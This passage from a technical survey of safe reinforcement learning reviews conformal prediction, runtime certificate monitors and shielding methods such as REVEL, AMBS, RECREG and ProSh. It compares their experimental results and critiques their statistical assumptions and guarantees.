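L cannot be observed directly, because each step of a run shows only one next state, not the whole distribution. The method therefore estimates an upper bound on L by averaging, over many steps, one minus the probability that the latent model gave to the code that actually came next. About 21,900 steps are enough to estimate this average to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, but the factor γ/(1 − γ) then multiplies the error. To estimate the final probability to within one percentage point, the formula requires about 215 million steps. The formula also assumes that the steps are independent, although neighbouring steps in a run resemble each other.

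The substitute for L can overestimate the loss in random environments. A slow step in the doorway has three possible outcomes, so even a perfect model scores 1 − (0.19² + 0.01² + 0.80²) = 0.32 there, although its true loss is zero. The measured bound can therefore be useful only where the next code is almost certain.

The theorem also has limits. The bound is an average over visited states, so the model may be badly wrong in rare states, where many accidents happen. Discounting gives late failures less weight. The policy must also keep returning to the same long-run mix of states, as it does in tasks that restart regularly. The guarantee covers the simplified policy, so an engineer has to deploy that policy instead of the original network.

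Training can also fail. On CartPole, the autoencoder at first mapped all states to just two codes. Increasing how often recordings with rare codes were replayed prevented this. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) replaces the training objective with one based on a different distance between distributions. The new objective produced simplified policies up to ten times faster and generally gave better abstractions. Some of these policies outperformed the originals.

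### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the error of a prediction, without modeling the environment. The prediction can come from any source, such as a neural network that forecasts where people will walk.

Suppose the delivery robot has 99 recorded runs. An engineer scores each run by the largest distance between a person's predicted and actual positions at any time in the run. If the next run is like the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded score. If that recorded score is 0.4 metres, a controller that keeps an extra 0.4 metres from every predicted position has at least a 95% chance of allowing for the prediction error throughout the next run.

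In general, the bound is the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest of K recorded scores. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests this rule on a robot that must reach two places whose positions it knows only from noisy sensors. The controller steers closer to each measured position than the task requires, by a margin equal to the bound. The target was for the sensor errors to stay within the bound in 95% of cases. Over 500 repetitions, they did so in 96.3% of cases with 100 recorded measurements, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000.

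Rare failures are a problem here too, because for a failure probability δ, the rule gives a finite bound only with at least (1 − δ)/δ recordings. That is 19 recordings for a probability of 5% and 999,999 for one in a million.

The 95% is also an average over many possible sets of recordings. For any one set of 99, the true figure typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. Lindemann and colleagues give a stricter rule for engineers who want a guarantee about their own set. Under this rule, an engineer with 1,000 recordings who wants 99% confidence that the bound covers at least 95% of future runs has to use the 999th smallest score instead of the 951st, and the 999th may be far larger.

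These guarantees require exchangeability, the assumption that the recorded runs and the new one could have occurred in any order with the same probability. Recordings from a simulator don't satisfy it if the real building differs from the simulated one. Even without such a difference, feedback between the robot and the people around it can violate the assumption. If the robot starts to keep a greater distance, people may walk differently, and the old recordings no longer describe them. Consecutive time steps are not exchangeable either, which is why the score in the example summarises a whole run. Some extensions allow conditions to change between the recordings and the new run, but they need some information about the change.

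### Checking a certificate during operation

A monitor can test the assumptions behind a guarantee while the system runs. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) applies this to neural barrier functions that take too much computation to verify over the whole state space. Its monitor checks only the region that the system can reach soon.

At each step, the monitor uses the equations of motion and the control limits to compute an enclosure of all states that the system could reach within a chosen time. If the enclosure touches no unsafe state, the check is complete. Otherwise, the monitor searches for the edge of the certified region between the current state and the unsafe one. A ReLU certificate is linear wherever its units keep the same on-or-off pattern, so the monitor can test the conditions on each linear piece with linear inequalities.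 It then moves to neighbouring pieces until it has covered the part of the edge inside the enclosure. If a condition fails, a backup controller takes over.

The test case was a satellite approaching another, with six variables describing the system. An ordinary verifier proved two small certificates correct in 50 and 253 seconds, but timed out after two hours on one with eight layers of 16 units. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average when looking up to 20 seconds ahead, and the controller acts every 100 milliseconds. For the certificate on which the verifier timed out, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

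The soundness theorem requires every check to finish in time, and an average check time cannot show that they all do. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that checks take longer near the edge of the certified region, where the backup controller has the least time to react. The monitor relies on the equations of motion, so it cannot detect errors in them.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* addresses that last gap for systems with noise. A single rise in the certificate V does not show that the certificate is invalid, because V only has to avoid rising on average. The monitor therefore starts with a wealth of 1 and, at each step, bets part of it on V rising faster than the certificate permits. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can increase the expected wealth, so the wealth is itself a nonnegative supermartingale. The argument that bounds the risk of reaching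 a bad state then shows that the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, the level at which the monitor raises an alarm. This guarantee holds even though the monitor checks after every step, whereas an ordinary interval loses its guarantee when it is repeatedly recomputed.

In one example, a robot moves forward 1 centimetre or slips back 1 centimetre at each step, and the certificate assumes that it slips a quarter of the time. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. At the assumed rate, the average multiplier is 1. If the ground is steeper and the robot slips half the time, the wealth typically grows by about 10% per step and passes 20 after about 32 steps.

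Smaller changes take much longer to detect. In a heating system that lost 8% of its heat, the certificate failed only at some temperatures. A monitor that gave more weight to past observations from similar states raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations, while one that weighted all observations equally never did. When a controller lost 5% of its strength, the certificate was invalid at every step, yet each monitor detected the change in fewer than half of the runs. All the monitors detected a 20% loss in every run.

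The 5% limit applies to false alarms, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the certificate still holds. A robot can crash without warning before the wealth reaches 20. An alarm is evidence against this certificate but does not prove that the system is unsafe.

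## Training experiments in grid worlds, simulated robots and Atari games

A network often behaves worst while it is still learning, so researchers count how often an agent breaks a safety rule during training. They compare this count and the agent's return (its total reward per episode) with those of other methods, called baselines. Because training involves chance, they repeat it with several random seeds, each giving an independent run.

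### REVEL: a network paired with a program

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents REVEL, a method meant to keep every policy that occurs during training safe in the worst case. Verifying the network after each update would take too long, since the best verifiers could not verify any network from the paper's benchmarks within half an hour. REVEL avoids verifying the network. It pairs the network f with a simple program g, which serves as a shield, and a set of states φ, which is used to prove that g is safe. The set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and no disturbance in the model can push the system out of φ while g picks the actions.

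At each step, REVEL uses a worst-case model to compute every state the network's action could lead to. If all of these states lie in φ, REVEL executes the action. Otherwise it executes g's action instead. In both cases the system stays in φ, whatever the network's weights are.

The quality of g determines how much freedom the network has. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 10 metres per second and g brakes at 2 m/s². The car needs 25 metres to stop, so φ excludes states at that speed with less room. If g brakes at 5 m/s², the car needs only 10 metres, and the network can stay in control for longer. REVEL therefore improves the shield during training by repeating three operations:

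1. Lift: train a network to imitate the current g.
2. Update: improve the network with gradient steps while g and φ stay fixed.
3. Project: find a new program that imitates the combined policy as closely as possible and that a verifier can prove safe.

The programs are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the states into regions and compute the action in each region with a linear formula. To find a better program, REVEL cuts a region in two and fits a formula to each half. After each adjustment, it moves the coefficients back into a box of values for which it has proved every formula safe.

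The network learns nothing from steps on which g acts, because the outcome doesn't depend on the network. Anderson and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting loss of performance, and this bound grows with the share of such steps. However, the proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is rarely true in practice.

The REVEL experiments used ten simulated control problems whose inputs are a few physical quantities, such as position and speed. Training lasted 100,000 to 400,000 steps, with five random seeds. The baselines were DDPG (a standard algorithm for continuous actions) with a penalty for safety violations; CPO, which tries to keep the expected number of violations below a limit; and a version of REVEL whose shield never changes. The table shows the average number of violations per training run for six of the problems, and REVEL's training time.

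| Problem | DDPG | CPO | REVEL's training time | Share spent on the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 19 min | 5% |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 23 min | 8% |
| Obstacle in the path | 96 | 119 | 7.2 h | 83% |
| Road with noise | 1,130 | 8,526 | 3.8 h | 93% |
| Two-dimensional road with noise | 107 | 0 | 7.3 h | 96% |
| Loop around an obstacle | 4,956 | 22 | 5.6 h | 78% |

DDPG and CPO each violated the safety rule in eight of the ten problems. REVEL is proven not to violate it during or after training. REVEL performed about as well as DDPG or better on seven problems. It beat CPO on four and the fixed shield on four. In cruise control, the trained DDPG and CPO policies crashed into the car ahead, while the fixed shield made the car slow down earlier than necessary. REVEL braked later than the fixed shield and still avoided a crash.

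The proof covers a fixed number of steps and depends on a worst-case model that the researchers built by hand for each problem. Such a model also needs limits on the disturbances. In the cruise-control problem, the acceleration of the car ahead follows a normal distribution with the tails cut off. Without this cutoff, any acceleration would be possible, and no worst case would exist.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two later methods that address drawbacks of such shields. Dynamic model predictive shielding (2024), which Isil Dillig of the REVEL team co-developed, replaces the fixed backup policy with a planner that considers safety and progress on the task. Verification-guided shielding (2024) analyses the network, then turns on the shield only in regions where the network may be unsafe.

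### Probabilistic logic shields

REVEL has to know the current state, but a robot with a camera can only estimate it. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, let the shield work with these uncertain estimates. Their shield changes the probability of each action instead of allowing or blocking it:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / Σ π(b | s) · P(safe | s, b),

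where π is the network's policy, π⁺ is the shielded policy, and the sum runs over all actions b. Actions that are safer than average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

The probability of being safe comes from a short logic program. In the paper's example, a detector estimates that there is an obstacle ahead of a car with probability 0.8, and a rule states that accelerating toward an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose the only alternative is braking, which is always safe, and the network chooses each action half of the time. The shielded probability of accelerating is

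0.5 × 0.28 / (0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.219.

The chance of a crash falls from 36% to about 16%. Yang and colleagues prove that, according to the logic program, the shielded policy is always at least as safe as the original, but they set no upper limit on the remaining risk.

An ordinary shield has to round the detector's estimate to yes or no. When the estimate is 0.8, it blocks acceleration entirely, which is safer than the probabilistic shield. When the estimate is 0.4, it treats the road as clear and leaves the network's choice unchanged, although accelerating still carries a 36% crash risk. The probabilistic shield reduces the probability of accelerating to 39% in that case.

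Gradients pass through the formula because it uses only multiplication, addition and division. If the network raises its probability of accelerating from 50% to 51%, the shielded probability rises from 21.9% to 22.6%. The training algorithm can calculate this effect for every network weight, so it optimises the shielded policy that the agent follows. With an ordinary shield, training usually updates the network as if it had chosen the actions itself, even though the shield rejected some of its proposals. Yang and colleagues also add a penalty of −α · log P(safe | s) under the shielded policy, scaled by α. The logic program rates all actions in each state, so the network learns to avoid a dangerous action without trying it.

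They claim that training converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect. But the theorem they rely on guarantees only a local optimum, so training may still settle on a policy worse than the best safe one.

The tests used three games, each in two versions. In Stars and Pacman, the agent collects stars on a 15-by-15 grid while avoiding fires or moving ghosts. In Car Racing, it has to stay off the grass. The policy received reduced greyscale images, and separate networks detected nearby hazards. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps with five seeds. For agents with noisy detectors, the table shows violations during training followed by return, both scaled to between 0 and 1 for each game.

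| Game | PPO without a shield | Rejecting shield | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, reliable moves | 0.90; 0.68 | 0.00; 0.61 | 0.01; 0.74 |
| Stars, random moves | 0.89; 0.50 | 0.59; 0.43 | 0.35; 0.46 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92; 0.74 | 0.72; 0.71 | 0.65; 0.71 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82; 0.56 | 0.67; 0.46 | 0.59; 0.62 |
| Car Racing, smooth track | 0.60; 0.77 | 0.82; 0.83 | 0.18; 0.83 |
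| Car Racing, winding track | 0.55; 0.58 | 0.51; 0.67 | 0.17; 0.74 |

The probabilistic shield had the fewest violations in five of the six versions and came within 0.01 of the best in the other. But it did not make the agents safe. In Pacman with one ghost, its result of 0.65 corresponds to about 4,550 violations. The result is the same with perfect detectors, so detector errors do not explain it. On the smooth track, the rejecting shield caused more violations than using no shield. Its rules cover only where the grass is, not the car's inertia.

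Looking further ahead improves safety but sharply increases computation time. In a separate Pacman test, extending the lookahead from one step to three reduced violations from 0.82 to 0.57 and increased the time for one evaluation from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. With four steps, an evaluation took 27 seconds, and the researchers reported no training results for that setting.

### Shielding with learned world models

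A logic program needs rules that someone has written. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, instead let the agent learn to predict danger. Their method, AMBS, uses the world model of DreamerV3, an algorithm that compresses images into a short internal description and predicts how it will change. The agent has a task policy, which seeks reward, and a backup policy, which only avoids violations. At each step, the program does the following:

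1. It encodes the current image.
2. It imagines many possible futures, with the task policy choosing the actions.
3. It estimates the risk from the share of futures that contain a violation.
4. It takes the task policy's action if the risk is low enough, and the backup policy's action otherwise.

The world model learns to recognise violations from labelled experience, so the agent usually has to cause some before it can predict them.

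The safety theorem allows for errors from both sampling and the world model. To estimate the risk to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, the program needs at least (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ) imagined futures, or 2,952 when ε = δ = 0.05. The world model must also be accurate in every state. With the same ε and futures of 20 steps, the total error in each predicted distribution can be at most 0.125 percentage points. Over 20 steps, these errors can add up to 2.5 of the 5 percentage points allowed, which leaves 2.5 for sampling error.

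Goodall and Belardinelli call this requirement strong and note that it may hold only after the agent has explored the whole state space. They did not measure whether their trained models met it. The guarantee also assumes that the backup policy has finished learning, and it covers only as many steps as the agent imagines ahead.

The AMBS experiments used three Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated robot drives to goals while avoiding hazards. The agent receives a 64-by-64 colour image (12,288 numbers) and outputs two continuous forces. The baseline was DreamerV3 with a penalty that adjusts automatically to the number of violations. Each agent trained with five seeds on one 24-gigabyte graphics card, but the paper gives no training times. The table shows the simplest version of AMBS, which also penalises the task policy for expected violations.

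| Task | Training frames | AMBS: violations | AMBS: return | Baseline: violations | Baseline: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 9,354 | 17.3 | 24,996 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 29,720 | 10.6 | 52,157 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 11,423 | 8.9 | 28,639 | 11.2 |

AMBS reduced violations by 43% to 63%, but they still occurred about once every 50 to 107 frames. On PointGoal2, the shielded agent earned a third less reward, so it may have encountered fewer hazards partly because it reached fewer goals.

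Without the penalty, the task policy kept steering through a hazard toward a goal, and the backup policy kept stopping it. The simple penalty was not stable over long training either. After 10 million frames on PointGoal1, the version with this penalty scored 16.6, compared with 19.5 for a version based on probabilistic logic shields and 19.7 for the baseline.

### RECREG and the Atari results

AMBS intervenes when the task policy would probably cause an accident if it continued, which can be too early. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. A task policy that never surfaces will eventually cause an accident, but its early actions do no harm because a backup policy could still bring the submarine up in time.

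The shield in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) estimates the risk of taking the proposed action once and then following a backup policy. If this risk is below a limit for the current step, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. RECREG has three modes. The exact mode is given all transition probabilities, the model-based mode estimates them from experience, and the model-free mode learns the risk directly.

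According to the main safety theorem, the total risk stays within the safety threshold if the backup policy's own risk at the start is below the threshold and the step limits add up to no more than the threshold. The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the threshold is 5% and a run has two steps, each with a limit of 2.5%. The first step carries an unavoidable risk of 4%, which exceeds the step limit, so the backup policy acts but cannot reduce the risk. On the second step, the backup policy would carry no risk, but the task policy proposes an action with a risk of 2%. The shield allows this action because its risk is below the step limit, and the total risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.02 ≈ 5.9%.

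The proof leaves out the risk that the backup policy takes before a later task action. An argument like the one for supermartingale certificates gives a correct bound of the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the step limits. Choosing step limits that add up to the threshold minus the initial risk therefore repairs the guarantee.

The model-based mode also needs far more data than an experiment can supply. For a 5% threshold, 100-step runs, a 20-step lookahead and 100 states, the formula requires on the order of 10¹¹ visits to each state-action pair. The experiments therefore test how well the method works with much less data.

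Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with seven other methods on small MDPs, including grid worlds and a Pacman game, using ten seeds. They report that it reached the required safety probability in almost all cases, with exceptions mainly in the larger models. They also compared the exact mode with the 2025 shield in which an agent budgets its risk across possible next states. Each cell shows the observed share of safe episodes, followed by the return.

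| Environment | Required | RECREG | Risk-budget shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1%; −21.4 | 99.0%; −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100%; 1.00 | 97.8%; 0.93 |
| Colour Bomb | 99% | 99.7%; 26.3 | 98.5%; 19.0 |
| Small Pacman | 99% | 99.7%; 0.995 | 99.3%; 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward in all four environments, probably because its agent only has to choose an action, not a set of budgets. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety once. If the figures cover 1,000 episodes (the last 100 from each of ten runs), chance could explain both shortfalls. RECREG's shortfall could also be due to the less cautious rule it uses in practice. This rule carries unused risk forward, so the step limits can add up to more than the threshold, and the theorem does not apply.

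For image inputs, RECREG uses DreamerV3 and estimates the risk from imagined futures, as AMBS does. The tests on Seaquest used two rules and five seeds. One rule requires the submarine to surface only with a rescued diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never be hit. The other requires it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Goodall and Belardinelli report that RECREG earned more reward than ordinary DreamerV3, DreamerV3 with an automatic penalty, and AMBS, and rarely broke either rule. The first rule is a weak test because it largely describes good play, and ordinary DreamerV3 rarely broke it either.

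Bounded prescience, an earlier method for Atari games, doesn't use a learned model. Giacobbe and colleagues introduced it in 2021 to shield trained agents by simulating the game itself a few steps ahead. As Goodall and Belardinelli explain, this requires a simulator, and a guarantee may require checking every possible path. If each step has two random outcomes, 20 steps give about a million paths. A short lookahead can also detect danger too late. If the submarine needs 30 steps to surface, a ten-step lookahead won't detect that it will run out of oxygen until it can no longer surface in time.

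### ProSh: a budget without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adapts the risk-budget shield to environments without a known or learned model. The budget limits the expected total discounted cost instead of the probability of a violation. A network called the backup critic estimates the lowest cost the agent could still achieve after each action. If the proposed policy would exceed the budget, the shield mixes it with the action that has the lowest estimated cost.

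For example, if the budget is 0.5 and the proposed and safest actions have expected costs of 1 and 0, the shield picks each action half of the time (ignoring discounting), so the expected cost is exactly 0.5. A shield that blocks every action above the budget would forbid the proposed action and lose its reward.

The expected cost is at most the initial budget plus 2γΔ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and Δ is the critic's largest error in any state. With a budget of 10, γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, the guaranteed limit is 29.8. The guarantee holds throughout training, but Δ is usually large at the start and cannot be established by testing a sample of states. The proof that the shield permits the best safe policy covers only environments without randomness.

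The experiments used six Safety Gymnasium tasks with three random seeds. Two tasks limit the speed of simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, whose states consist of 17 and 11 numbers respectively. In the other four, a simple robot or a car drives in circles or to a goal. The baselines were two versions of the TD3 algorithm with automatic penalties, CPO and the similar FOCOPS, and PPO-Saute, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state.

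ProSh stayed below the cost limit of 10 throughout training on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and after a short initial phase on both circle tasks. On the two goal tasks, its average cost was below the limit of 5, but the variation between runs extended above it. PPO-Saute stayed safe on both goal tasks but got almost no reward there. On Hopper, PPO-Saute was safe and got the highest reward of all the methods. CPO and FOCOPS got more reward than ProSh on the goal tasks but exceeded the cost limit. The paper gives no computing times.

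### A toolkit for exact models

When an environment has a model, the practical obstacle is often the software. Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy, released in June 2026, connects a shield generator based on Storm to Gymnasium, the standard Python interface for training agents. An engineer supplies a PRISM model, a safety property, a risk threshold and a function that translates observations into model states. TempestPy generates the PRISM model automatically for MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds.

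The shield allows an action if the lowest risk achievable after taking it is within the threshold. If no action meets this condition, the shield allows the least risky ones. Pranger and Könighofer state that the shield provably enforces the threshold, but this applies to each action separately, so the total risk of a run can exceed the threshold, as with the delta-shield.

They trained PPO agents with and without a shield in two grid worlds, with five runs each. In one, the agent moved on slippery ground near lava. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% kept the number of falls low, while the unshielded agent learned the task but continued to fall. In the other, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shield had a threshold of zero and assumed the opponent could make any legal move. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent was still getting caught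 at the end of training. The software stores every state explicitly, so it works only for small models.

### What the baselines lack

Many of these comparisons give the shielded agent information that some of its competitors have to learn from accidents.

| Experiment | Safety knowledge supplied in advance | Baselines with the same knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| REVEL | worst-case model and a safe starting program | fixed shield |
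| Probabilistic logic shields | hazard detectors and rules | rejecting shields |
| RECREG, exact mode | all transition probabilities | risk-budget shield |
| TempestPy | complete PRISM model | none |
| AMBS and RECREG with images | none | all |
| ProSh | none | all |

Unshielded PPO learns that lava is dangerous only by falling in, so its falls in the TempestPy test mainly show how much the model helps. The comparison between REVEL and a version with a fixed shield is more informative, because both use the same model and only one improves its shield. The AMBS comparison is also fair in this respect, since both agents learn the same kind of world model from the same labels.

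Tuning can also favour one method over another. Yang and colleagues chose the weight α separately for each game to minimise violations. They tuned one of the rejecting shields in the same way, but not PPO. The baselines for ProSh used the settings supplied with a software library. Anderson and colleagues made CPO stricter by lowering its tolerance for violations from 25 to 1, but CPO still limits violations only on average and is not designed to prevent every one.

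Experiments with few random seeds can miss training runs that go badly wrong. If one run in five fails, the chance of seeing no failures is 51% with three seeds, 33% with five and 11% with ten.

Observing no violations does not prove that a policy is safe. If RECREG's perfect score on bridge crossing covers 1,000 episodes of one unchanged policy, it is still consistent with a failure risk of up to 0.37% per episode, at 95% confidence. A count over a whole training run mixes thousands of different policies, so it can't be used to calculate a confidence interval for the final policy's failure risk.

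### Guarantees for policies that use images

None of the image-based experiments proves a limit on real violations. The theorem for probabilistic logic shields compares two policies according to the shield's own rules and detectors. Yang and colleagues report that the detectors were more than 99% accurate, but they tested only 100 images, too few to establish an error rate below 1%. The guarantees for AMBS and the image version of RECREG depend on the accuracy of a world model, which the experiments did not establish.

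A shield can give stronger guarantees for Atari agents when it does not have to interpret the screen. Bounded prescience and the classical Seaquest shield by Alshiekh and colleagues both rely on the game simulator instead, but a robot with only a camera has no equivalent.

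## Case studies with cameras and physical machines

Nobody can list all the images that a robot's camera might record, so case studies measure how often the neural network that processes them is wrong, or assume a limit on its errors. Such a study can show that a method's assumptions hold for at least one machine or data set, but it cannot establish a failure rate because a few chosen runs are not a random sample of the conditions the machine will encounter.

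### Replacing the camera with a table of errors

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, receives a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. A simple controller then steers left, right or straight on. The researchers replaced the camera and the network with a random component that turns each true state into an estimate, so they did not verify the network over all images. They took the component's probabilities from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gave each answer for test images of each true class.

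Suppose the delivery robot's network has to tell the hall from the doorway, and an engineer tests it on 1,000 labelled images of each.

| True place | Answer "hall" | Answer "doorway" |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 990 | 10 |
| Doorway | 400 | 600 |

The robot's safest policy is to move slowly in the hall and fast in the doorway, but it relies on the network to identify where it is. The network misreads the doorway 40% of the time, so there the robot moves fast with probability 0.6 and slowly with probability 0.4. The risk from the doorway is d = 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × (0.01 + 0.80d), so d is 2.35%. The risk from the hall is h = 0.99 × (0.5h + 0.5d) + 0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95d), so h is 2.45%. Both are below the robot's 3% threshold.

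In this calculation, errors are independent from one step to the next. Suppose instead that low sun causes the errors, and the network repeats its first answer for as long as the robot stays in the same place. Then 40% of the robots that reach the doorway move slowly until they get through or crash, with a 5% risk of crashing. Now d is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 5% = 3.2%, and the total risk is 3.25%, above the threshold. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases because it doesn't record the order of the images. In the hall, however, persistent errors slightly reduce the risk, because a robot that lingers there would have several chances to make a mistake if its errors were independent.

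### The taxiing results

For TaxiNet, Boeing supplied 11,108 labelled images. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the distance from the centre line into five classes and the heading into three. The network chose the right distance class for 62% of the images and the right heading class for 70%. PRISM computed the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. In an earlier simulator study, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's requirement was stricter, allowing at most 1.5 metres from the line.

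A query over 30 time steps took less than 0.1 seconds, because the size of the model does not depend on the size of the network. The paper shows the failure probabilities only in charts, but its printed model gives enough detail to calculate the risk over the first two steering decisions. An aircraft that starts on the line, pointing straight ahead, makes a needless right turn with probability 26.6%. It then turns right again with probability 3.7%, which the model counts as a heading failure. The risk after two decisions is therefore about 1%. That figure depends heavily on how coarse the model is, since two turns in the same direction are enough to exceed 35 degrees.

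The researchers also added a run-time guard, a set of rules on the network's internal values that flag images it is likely to misjudge. When an image is flagged, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. About 82% of the test images passed, and the network got the heading class right on 76% of those. With the guard, the two-decision risk falls to about 0.4%.

If each image fails independently with probability 0.179, the probability of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But glare or a dirty lens that spoils one image will probably spoil the next nine too, so the real system could abort far more often.

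These numbers assume, as Păsăreanu and colleagues state, that the test images are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A change in lighting alone can violate this assumption. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate TaxiNet matrices for bright and dark conditions. Counting only the four classes in its excerpted table, the network correctly classified a centred, straight aircraft in 91% of bright images and 44% of dark ones. For an aircraft off to one side but pointing straight, the share fell from 85% to 11%. Darkness lasts from one image to the next, so these errors come in long runs, and a matrix averaged over both conditions would misstate the error rates in each.

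To account for sampling error, the 2023 study computed confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but only for a very short horizon, because computations for longer horizons exceeded a two-hour limit. The intervals also do not cover any confusion that never occurred in the data.

### Monitors from a proved model of motion

A theorem prover can establish which actions are safe without dividing positions and speeds into classes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) starts from a short program that repeatedly makes one of the controller's permitted choices and then follows the differential equations of motion. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks a proof that every run of this program stays safe. The proof is symbolic, so it covers all real-valued states and runs of any length.

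A train in Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, makes a good example. The train is at position x with speed v and has to stop before point e. It can brake at rate B or accelerate at rate A, and it chooses again after at most T seconds. Its stopping distance is v²/(2B), and the proof shows that x + v²/(2B) ≤ e remains true forever. Braking is always allowed. Accelerating is allowed only if

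x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e,

which leaves room to speed up for T seconds and then stop. At 10 metres per second, with A and B both 1 m/s² and T one second, the train covers 10.5 metres while accelerating and needs another 60.5 to stop. It may accelerate only if at least 71 metres remain.

KeYmaera X turns the proof into two run-time checks. The controller monitor tests whether a proposed action is among those proved safe, as a shield does. The model monitor tests whether the last movement fits the equations. If the movement does not fit, the proof no longer applies, and Fulton and Platzer let the agent choose any action. A cautious engineer would probably make the agent brake instead.

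The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that follows another, storing the learned values in a table instead of a neural network. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the monitored policy and an ordinarily trained one from 12,848 starting states. The monitored policy never crashed, while the ordinary one crashed from 10,492 states. However, the monitored policy lost the car ahead in 12,375 cases and followed it properly in only 473, compared with 72 for the ordinary policy. When the researchers made the simulation depart from the model by randomly shifting the car's relative position 5% of the time, the monitored policy crashed from 5 starting states and the ordinary one from 10,561.

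### Monitors that use images

Fulton and Platzer's monitor receives exact positions. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, get the positions from an object detector, while the policy learns from the whole image. They assume that the detector never misplaces an object by more than a known distance ε and build this margin into the proof. If the detector can misplace the train's stopping point by 2 metres, the train may accelerate only with at least 73 metres left, rather than 71. If the policy proposes an unsafe action, the monitor picks one of the safe actions at random.

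The table gives medians over at least four training runs. In "pointmesses", the agent can earn extra reward by hitting obstacles and clearing up the debris, so the most rewarding behaviour is unsafe.

| Task | Unsafe actions: PPO | Unsafe actions: with monitor | Reward: PPO | Reward: with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting crosses, avoiding circles | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
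| Reaching a goal | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Pointmesses | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The theorem requires the detector's error to stay within the limit for every image along a run, so the guarantee would no longer hold if the detector missed a single obstacle. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild, but no one has proved that the detector stays within the limit. They also tested it on easy scenes made of simple drawings, and trained it by pasting one picture of each object onto a background. Images from an outdoor camera cannot be controlled this way. Probabilistic logic shields use the detector's own uncertainty instead of a hard error limit, but they do not guarantee absolute safety.

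### Monitors that loosen as they learn

A proof for the worst case can make a machine needlessly slow. If an unknown slope may weaken the train's braking by up to 0.5 m/s², the monitor has to allow 100 metres instead of 50 for stopping from 10 metres per second. Feng and colleagues prove safety for a whole family of models, with the bound on the disturbance left as a symbol. The monitor can then insert a tighter bound during operation without a new proof.

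The tighter bound comes from noisy measurements, so it may be wrong. If 100 measurements of a constant slope average 0.05 m/s² and each has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.1 m/s², the chance that the true value exceeds 0.102 m/s² is about one in ten million. Using 0.102 m/s² as the bound reduces the stopping distance to about 56 metres.

Each such inference uses part of a safety budget, and a run stays safe with probability at least 1 minus the total budget. The method hides the measured values from the agent and never reuses a measurement in a later inference. Otherwise the agent could wait for a lucky set of readings and base a bound on them.

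In simulation, Feng and colleagues compared the adaptive shield with a fixed shield and with no shield. No crashes occurred with either shield in training or testing.

| Task | Training crashes without a shield | Return: no shield | Return: adaptive shield | Return: fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
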